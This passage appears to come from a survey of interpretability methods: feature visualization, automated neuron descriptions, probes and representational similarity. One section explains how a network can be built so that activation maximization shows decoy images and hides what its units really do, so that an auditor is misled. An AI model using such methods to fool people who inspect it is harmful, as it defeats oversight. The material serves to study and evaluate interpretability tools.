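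Experts did no better than other participants. Feature maps chosen for their readability gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This gives little support to Kriegeskorte's earlier worry that published pictures show unusually readable units.

The task favours natural examples, because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network responds to natural input. Still, a participant could choose correctly just by matching grass in one photograph with grass in another, so the experiment does not directly test the claim about causes.

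Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim with an intervention in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two versions of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked online participants which version would activate the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the response should choose the version that leaves it visible. Participants were right 67 percent of the time with synthetic examples, and 66 to 67 percent with natural examples, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important place. Without any examples, they were right 60 percent of the time. Always choosing the version with the main object less covered would have given 63 percent.

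The square had a fixed size and often could not cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have hidden a small advantage of synthetic images. Even so, they gave no measurable benefit on the task where they should help if the causal argument is right. The images may contain causal information that people fail to extract. Both experiments used Olah and colleagues' method on InceptionV1, so they don't show how well the newer generators would do.

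### Networks with misleading images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that activation maximization gave false results. Their first method relies on the fact that images look different from photographs throughout the optimization. They trained a classifier *E* to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.5 percent accuracy, and built it into InceptionV1. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

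*A* = max(0, *D* − *k*(1 − *E*)) + max(0, *F* − *kE*),

where *F* is the original unit, *D* is a decoy and *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 0, so the first term vanishes and *A* behaves like *F*. During optimization, *E* is 1 and *A* behaves like *D*. The optimizer then produces whatever the decoy prefers, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

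The second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. The images optimized for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change. An auditor who relied on such images could therefore miss what a deliberately altered network does.

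Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary networks, which contain no deliberate decoys. They generated images for InceptionV1's output classes and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the generated images were about as similar to these photographs as photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third. Unusual colours and textures could explain some of the early difference, but the difference still means that a generated crocodile and a photographed one can drive the same output unit through different intermediate activations.

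In a standard ResNet-50, 156 channels never responded to any training image. The images generated for these silent channels looked no different from those for active ones. A generated image that activates a unit is therefore not evidence that the network uses the unit on natural input.

The method also has a mathematical limit. Suppose two units both respond least to plain grey and most to sharp stripes, but one responds almost fully to faint stripes, while the other hardly responds until the stripes are sharp. Activation maximization and minimization give the same images for both units, so nobody can tell from these images how either responds to faint stripes. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule based only on the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's response to another image than the midpoint between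 the two activations. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units are often more predictable, as the 82 percent in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows. Geirhos and colleagues do not rule the method out, and suggest designing networks whose units are simple enough for it to work reliably.

### Optimizing text

An optimizer can change an image gradually by making pixels slightly brighter or darker, but it can't change text this way because tokens are discrete. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which an optimizer could change gradually, but the result would usually lie between tokens and correspond to no text. Trying every text is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

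Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a method that others had developed to find prompts that make chat models misbehave. The method uses the gradient to estimate roughly how replacing each token would change the activation. It then runs full forward passes on a sample of the most promising replacements and uses the measured activations to choose which to keep.

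Without a regularizer, this can produce strings of unrelated word fragments. Thompson and colleagues therefore also optimize for fluency, measured by how well the language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Their program keeps a range of prompts, from fluent ones that produce moderate activations to less fluent ones that produce higher activations, so researchers don't have to choose a single λ in advance. They applied it to single neurons, the model's output scores and arbitrary directions in its activations.

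Optimized prompts can show how a neuron responds to text that differs somewhat from anything in the dataset. Because the optimization also favors fluent text, a prompt may contain words that make the sentence natural but don't affect the neuron. Researchers can check for such words by replacing one word at a time and measuring the activation again. A simpler alternative is to have a language model write new inputs that test a proposed description of the neuron.

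## Describing the neurons of language models automatically

A language model can test a description of a neuron by writing new text, but somebody has to write the description first. A complete catalogue for Llama-3.1-8B needs 917,504 descriptions, one for each sign of each neuron. An expert who wrote descriptions for Choi and colleagues took about 3.6 minutes to describe one sign of each neuron. At that pace, the catalogue would take 55,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work.

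People also have trouble explaining many neurons. In blinded experiments published in 2022 in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal for research on the internals of transformers, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35 percent of neurons. Using a different activation function raised this to 60 percent, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

### Explain, simulate and score

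In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description of neurons. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 both to write explanations and to test them. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the three-step procedure.

GPT-2 XL first processes tens of thousands of passages, and a program picks the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4, the explainer, receives these passages with the neuron's activation beside each token, scaled from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.

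Next, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It receives the explanation and a passage, but not the real activations, and predicts the activation at each token. It assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it assigns a 50% probability each to 8 and 10, the prediction is 9.

The score is the correlation between the real activations *a*ᵢ and the simulated ones *s*ᵢ:

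*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. Here is an invented neuron on a passage of six tokens, with simulated activations for two competing explanations:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "times of day" | Simulated from "verbs of movement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| leaves | 2 | 0 | 8 |
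| at | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| noon | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| tomorrow | 5 | 1 | 0 |

For "times of day", the top of the fraction is 61 and the bottom is √(76 × 62) ≈ 68.6, so the score is 0.89. "Verbs of movement" scores −0.18. "Times of day" still misses much of the neuron's response to "tomorrow", which suggests that "expressions of time" would fit better. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the score for "times of day" would still be 0.89 if the simulator halved all its predictions.

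In practice, a score is calculated over the tokens of many passages and depends on which passages are chosen. Most neurons respond rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. A high score on this mixture means that the explanation distinguishes a neuron's strongest responses from ordinary text, but it is little evidence that the explanation predicts intermediate responses.

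Bills and colleagues regarded the correlation as a cheap substitute for a test that intervenes on the network. In that test, the simulated activations replace the real ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and the score is

1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(mean).

Here *D*(simulated) measures how much the replacement changes the model's predictions of the next token, and *D*(mean) measures the change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real values. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation tracked this score reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, because an explainer could in principle produce wording that helps the simulator but means nothing to people.

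### Few good explanations for GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, looked back on it in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable.

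A low score could mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern, that the simulator misapplied a good explanation, or that the neuron has no short description. GPT-4 was certainly partly responsible, since its explanations were worse than those people wrote, and scores improved, though slowly, with stronger explainers. But scores also fell in deeper layers and dropped steeply for larger subject models, which suggests that some neurons are hard to describe briefly.

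In another experiment, the researchers took random directions in layer 10 (weighted combinations of its neurons) and had GPT-4 explain them. They then repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit the simulator's predictions better and had GPT-4 explain it again. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The loop can therefore produce high scores when there is something describable to explain. But the comparison favours the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to match an explanation and left the neurons unchanged. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses those directions.

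Testing an explainer separately requires units whose correct descriptions are already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of SASC, a method that summarises the short phrases that most activate a unit. Its developers built artificial units from known descriptions, such as "contains sarcasm", and SASC recovered 88 percent of the descriptions. It recovered about 67 percent when the collection of phrases was restricted or a lot of noise was added. These units were probably easier to explain than real neurons, because each was built to have a short description and the phrases came from the same dataset as the descriptions.

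In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations more strictly. They read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and no others. They also tested whether the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

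An explanation can score well and still fail such a test because, as EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, points out, correlation favours explanations that are too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", and the explanation is "the word 'stop'". The top-activating passages all contain the full phrase, so the simulator's predictions there are correct. Random passages seldom contain "stop", so the simulator has little chance to make a mistake on them. The explanation has high recall, because it covers nearly all of the neuron's responses, but low precision, because the neuron doesn't respond to most of the texts that fit it. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao had found a "don't stop" neuron, and OpenAI credits him with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

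### Training models to describe neurons

Choi and colleagues kept the loop but trained models for both roles and generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron. They also changed the format of the explainer's input. OpenAI's format put a number after every token, which broke up the text. Choi and colleagues instead put double braces around the parts with high activations, which kept the text whole and produced better descriptions.

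One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B shows why it helps to have several candidate explanations. Its top passages had no common topic. They included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about sets of data, a record of a software bug and an Italian sentence about black holes. Four of the explainer's five candidates, including technical terms, capitalised letters and mentions of stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which scored 0.86, was the fragment "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB", including its Cyrillic equivalent.

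To train the explainer, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They kept the best-scoring description for each sign and trained the same model on these. For the published database, they had the trained explainer write 25 candidates for each neuron and sign, then used the simulator to choose among them. More candidates helped, but with diminishing returns. Without the training, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the trained version's results with 50. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

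They then compared the program with a human expert on 100 random neurons. The program's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, so some of the program's lead may come from having 25 attempts. Both chose their best description using one set of passages and got their final score on another.

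The choice of simulator affected these scores more than whether a person or a program wrote the descriptions. The simulator was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Choi and colleagues had trained to predict activations from descriptions. When they replaced it with a larger Llama model without that training, the program's descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. The simulator, the subject model and the corpus all differed from OpenAI's, so the rise from OpenAI's average of 0.151 to 0.61 doesn't mean that descriptions became four times as good. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn connections between wording and activations that a human reader would not make, and so give high scores to less clear descriptions.

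Within Llama, the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In several layers, including 14 to 18, the scores formed two groups, so the average for each of these layers describes few of its neurons well.

### The two sides of a SwiGLU neuron

Tigges and colleagues, at Goodfire, studied a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its neurons multiply two weighted sums, as Llama's do, in a design that researchers call SwiGLU. The first sum is the gate *g*, the second is the up value *u*, and only the gate passes through SiLU:

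SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

The gate mostly decides whether the neuron responds, and the up value decides the sign:

| Gate | Up value | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | −0.07 | 0.2 |

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate can respond strongly only if the up value is very large. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Negative activations push the model's state in the opposite direction from positive ones, so the positive and negative sides of a neuron need separate descriptions.

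Two descriptions may still be too few. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons that separates all four sign combinations, and report that these sometimes have quite different functions. A list of a neuron's most positive and most negative activations rarely contains examples with a negative gate, because their activations are usually small.

Small activations can be important. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examined neurons whose weighted sums take very different negative values for similar inputs. These inputs are often words such as determiners and prepositions. Zeroing only the negative sums in a small group of these neurons disrupted the model's grammar, while control interventions did not. Descriptions based on the strongest activations would have missed this function.

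### Strong activations and modes

Tigges and colleagues tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on weak activations. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2.0, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6 percent.

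The figure depends on which neurons are counted. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are counted too. If all active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 percent is enough for the same loss. The Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, needed between 21.5 and 37.9 percent.

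Most of a neuron's influence on later layers in Qwen came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so Tigges and colleagues focused on describing these ranges. They grouped a neuron's uses within these ranges into modes. They traced which earlier neurons cause a response and which later neurons use it, rather than judging only whether the activating texts look alike. They then clustered these small circuits by the function they seem to serve.

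Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Two kinds of text that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network uses the neuron in the same way for both. Grouping text by how the network uses the neuron is more relevant than grouping it by topic, but the number of modes depends on how finely the clustering separates functions. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept.

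Comparing neurons with random directions can show whether having few modes is really a property of neurons. The examples that activate a random direction most strongly can also look orderly, as they did in BERT. If random directions also had only one or two modes, the method or the text would explain the result better than the neurons would. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute.

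### Agents that experiment on neurons

OpenAI's explainer worked from a fixed set of passages, whereas an agent can choose its next input based on how the neuron responded to the last one. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an early example of such an agent for vision models. When a user asks what a unit responds to, MAIA looks up the images that activate it most, generates or edits images to test an idea, and records the results before planning another experiment.

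Tigges and colleagues had research agents do this kind of work on language-model neurons and evaluated the agents' descriptions with four tests. Goodfire published an atlas in which anyone can browse neurons.

- Detection tests whether a judge model, given only the description, can tell which passages activate the neuron. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
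- Mode classification tests whether the description distinguishes the neuron's different uses, beyond showing that it responds at all.
- Simulation tests predictions for each token, as OpenAI's loop did. In the range of strong activations, simulated values recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Input synthesis tests whether a model can use the description to write text that activates the neuron. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

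The 73 percent is a share of the rise in loss that the best achievable replacement for an ablated neuron would reverse. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.012 and the best replacement would lower it by 0.010, recovering 73 percent means lowering it by 0.0073, or 61 percent of the original rise. The test resembles OpenAI's intervention score and is more informative than a correlation, because it weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions. However, neither the 73 nor the 95 percent can be compared directly with the correlations of 0.151 and 0.61.

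Input synthesis shows that a description contains enough information to find inputs that activate a neuron, including inputs that aren't in the corpus. As with generated pictures, a description that is too narrow can still pass this test. A language model can also write activating text without a description. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction in another model's residual stream. For most of the languages and subject areas held out of training, its text matched the chosen directions better than the best passages from a search through ten million tokens. Researchers can check every example by running it through the model under study.

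### High scores on easy tests

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the passages that do not activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds in one passage out of a hundred, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of both active and inactive passages. On an even mixture of the two, its accuracy is 95 percent. In 10,000 ordinary passages, however, it correctly selects 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly selects 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only 16 percent of the passages it selects activate the neuron. Random text also contains few near misses, such as "stop" without "don't", so it can make a broad description look more precise than it is. Choi and colleagues found that precision matters when people use descriptions to change a model's behaviour, because they need to know which related contexts do not activate a neuron.

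Random guessing also scores 50 percent on detection. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a network designed to keep only a few neurons active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons, then classified ten passages that activated each neuron and ten that did not. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, a relative improvement of 43 percent over an ordinary network with the same loss. That implies a score of about 61 percent for the ordinary network. The sparse network therefore scored about 37 points above guessing, more than three times the ordinary network's margin of about 11 points.

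Even a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. *DUNE* (2026) gives scores for three neurons in a small Gemma 3 model. The highest-scoring neuron, at 0.93, responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another scored 0.79 while responding to passages about chemistry, biology and software. *DUNE* splits such neurons into subunits, and the subunits it shows have more specific patterns, such as cell biology and sports scores.

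A stricter test can also reduce the share of units that count as successfully described. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for rules that describe the units of a sparse autoencoder. It found a rule for 79 percent of randomly chosen units, but only 26 percent passed a test on held-out data. The rules usually described the core of what a unit responds to and missed the rest. These units are learned features rather than a language model's own neurons, but the same gap can arise whenever a study counts the units it has described without testing the descriptions on new data.

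New data from the same corpus still leaves out unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this point about Goodfire's results because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Most descriptions cover only the inputs that excite a neuron and leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter or help count sentences. The same explanation would score equally well in both cases.

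*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B whose output was easier to interpret than its inputs. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. The description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John. Someone who read only the activating passages could conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated subjects. Cammarata describes a similar case, a Titanic neuron whose apparently unrelated uses often came before the word "boat". The tool that judged them had looked only at the preceding text.

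Neurons can also respond to similar inputs but have opposite effects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared what neurons in 12 models read from the residual stream with what they write back to it. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen the information they detected, while those in later layers tended more to remove it. A description such as "responds to French text" would fit both a neuron that strengthens the signal for French and one that weakens it.

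Incomplete descriptions can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and the words their outputs promote. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the selection used all three kinds of evidence, the result doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

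## Reading out what a whole layer represents

A layer can represent something only through several units together, and a description of one neuron can't capture it. In area 7a of the monkey brain, for example, only the population as a whole gave the position of a stimulus relative to the head. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists have often found single-neuron responses insufficient, and so study them alongside the joint activity of populations.

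### A property spread over two units

Suppose two units in an image network respond to four photographs like this:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dark | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, bright | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Cat, dark | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cat, bright | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The difference between the units' activations separates dogs from cats perfectly, but unit 1 alone looks like a brightness detector because its two strongest responses are to the bright photographs. Its mean activation is 5.5 for dogs and 4.5 for cats, which gives a selectivity index of only 1 / 10 = 0.1. If there were eight levels of brightness instead of two, each adding 1 to both activations, the best cutoff on unit 1 would sort 9 of 16 photographs correctly, hardly better than guessing.

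Unit 1 still carries a little information about the property. In general, if a weighted sum separates two groups of stimuli, the average activation of at least one unit must differ between the groups. In a layer of thousands of units, however, each of these differences can be too small to notice. Similarly, Yang and Wang point out that biological neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to complicated mixtures of the variables in a task.

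### Linear probes

A linear probe learns such a weighted sum from labelled examples, while the network itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property it computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights, *b* a constant and σ the same S-shaped function as in the DreamSim score. The result is the estimated probability that the stimulus has the property. In the example, *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0 would give 0.73 for every dog and 0.27 for every cat.

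Training looks for the weights that minimize

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(correct label) + α|*w*|².

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability, and the second penalizes large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss to test whether a probe can classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from the activations at their last token.

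A probe's accuracy on its training examples is not evidence of what a layer represents when there are few examples. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe on it has 4,097 adjustable values and can almost always fit 4,097 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen. They also have to choose which layer to probe, and choosing the layer with the best test score would favour lucky results. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes on a model's activations, taken before it began its answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The researchers held out 20 percent of the training data to choose the layer, token position and penalty, and used the test set only once.

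A random split is not enough if the examples are related to one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) recorded a model's hidden states while it wrote out its reasoning, then copied the state at one token into a second run in which the model had to answer directly. On average, copying recovered the answer for 17 percent of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper then used linear probes, one for each task and layer, to predict from a state alone whether copying it would recover the answer.

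The researchers divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. States from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a random split of the states would have put near-duplicates of training examples into the test set. They measured performance by AUROC rather than accuracy, because a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83 percent of the time for Llama. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

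### Control tasks

A probe that does well on a fair test set may still have learned the task itself. If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it, just as a network can learn to recognise cats from raw pixels.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between part-of-speech accuracy and control-task accuracy selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

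| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good at labelling parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any arbitrary labelling of words. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Dropout, the most popular way to limit what probes can learn at the time, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorized a good deal, getting 71 percent of the random tags right.

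Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task can change which layer seems to represent a property best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second had a larger gap between part-of-speech and control-task accuracy (31.4 against 26.0 percentage points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe with both tasks.

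*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. A control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. The ideal model for the task therefore only memorizes, and the task hardly resembles language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe scores worse if it needs a lot of capacity or data to fit the labels. Unlike the control task, this measure does not require tuning the probe's settings.

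### Probes on new kinds of input

Control tasks don't show whether a probe will work outside its training dataset. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The models included Qwen3, Gemma, Mistral and Llama, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. On essays from the training corpora, the linear probe for Qwen3-4B sometimes predicted levels outside the scale but still recognised intermediate essays. On other corpora, predictions outside the scale were far more common, and from about layer 25 onwards no linear pattern carried over.

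The researchers interpret this as a change from a linear to a nonlinear representation of proficiency in the model. The probe may also have relied on something correlated with proficiency in the training corpora, such as the topics advanced learners wrote about.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) helps explain such failures, using probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes could partly separate correct from incorrect answers when their training and test data came from the same source. They did so less well when the researchers left the test dataset out of training, and the separation mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Yet linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately did well. The activations therefore contained the information in each dataset, but its relation to them had changed. In the two-unit example,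 this would happen if dogs in drawings activated unit 2 more than unit 1. A probe trained on photographs would then get every drawing wrong, although a new probe could separate the drawings perfectly.

Some probes do work on inputs unlike their training data. *H-Probes* (2026) trained probes to read positions in a hierarchy, such as the depth of a node in a tree, from language models' activations. Probes trained on trees one or two levels deep also worked on trees three or four levels deep. The deeper trees can't repeat training examples, so this is much better evidence of a general representation than high accuracy on a random split. The structure also appeared in more natural material such as GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probes worked best between about layers 25 and 35. Removing the structure from the activations made the models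 perform significantly worse.

### Comparing the distances between stimuli

A probe needs labels and tests one property at a time. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead measures how differently a layer responds to each pair of stimuli. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the table of these distances shows which distinctions a representation emphasizes and which it plays down.

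Suppose that a layer has two units, and that their activations are (4, 1) for a dog, (4, 2) for a cat and (1, 5) for a chair. The distance between the dog and the chair is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the full dissimilarity matrix is:

| | Dog | Cat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Chair | 5 | 4.2 | 0 |

The layer separates animals from furniture much more than it separates the two animals. Now suppose that the same three pictures produce distances of 3 (dog–cat), 8 (dog–chair) and 7 (cat–chair) in a region of the brain. The numbers differ, but both sets have the same order. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, expresses this by comparing the distances two at a time:

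τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons.

Here τ is 3/3 = 1. If the dog–chair distance in the brain were 6, one of the three comparisons would be reversed, and τ would fall to (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

The comparison uses only distances between stimuli, so it does not require matching units to biological neurons. The two systems can have different numbers of units, and the recordings can come from different instruments. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential use of RSA by Kriegeskorte and coworkers, who compared brain scans of people with recordings from biological neurons in monkeys. Both covered the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects.

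### AlexNet's layers beside the visual cortex

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used these recordings to test 37 model representations, including the layers of AlexNet. The stimuli were 96 colour images of isolated objects, which give 4,560 distances per matrix. RSA did not require fitting weights from model units to brain responses, which would have taken much more data because one representation had 2.9 million units. The table gives Kendall's τ between each layer's matrix and those of three brain areas.

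| AlexNet layer | Human IT | Monkey IT | Human early visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 8 (class scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Resemblance to IT increased from layer 1 to layer 7, while resemblance to early visual cortex peaked at layer 2 and then declined. Its order of processing therefore roughly matched the brain's, although the network was trained only on labelled photographs. The last layer does not fit this pattern, perhaps because its 1,000 units represent ImageNet's particular categories. A combination of 27 other models, most of them untrained or trained without labels, reached only 0.17 for human IT.

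A τ of 0.24 is a modest agreement. Ignoring ties, it means 62 percent of the comparisons came out in the same order, where chance would give 50 percent. But the brain data are noisy, and Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte estimated that even a perfect model would score only between 0.26 and 0.48. AlexNet mainly lacked IT's strong division into categories, such as animate and inanimate things. When the two researchers added classifiers for animate things, faces and bodies, and fitted the weight of each component to the human data, τ rose to 0.38 on images left out of the fitting. That score is within the range for a perfect model, but it no longer tests the network as trained. No layer matched the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes.

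Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) later found, in *Representational structure or task structure?*, that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from brain scans adds spurious structure to the brain's similarity matrix. This could affect the values for human IT, but it is unlikely to explain the rise across layers, because the monkey data, which came from direct recordings, show the same rise.

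### Centered kernel alignment and its bias

Many comparisons of layers now use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* be a table of activations with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and *Y* the same for another layer or a brain area. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula compares two similarity matrices, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, which contain the dot product of every pair of stimuli. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1.

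Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) showed why a similarity measure should not ignore this stretching. If a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure that ignores it generally gives the same score for any two sets of activations, so the score can't show how similar they are.

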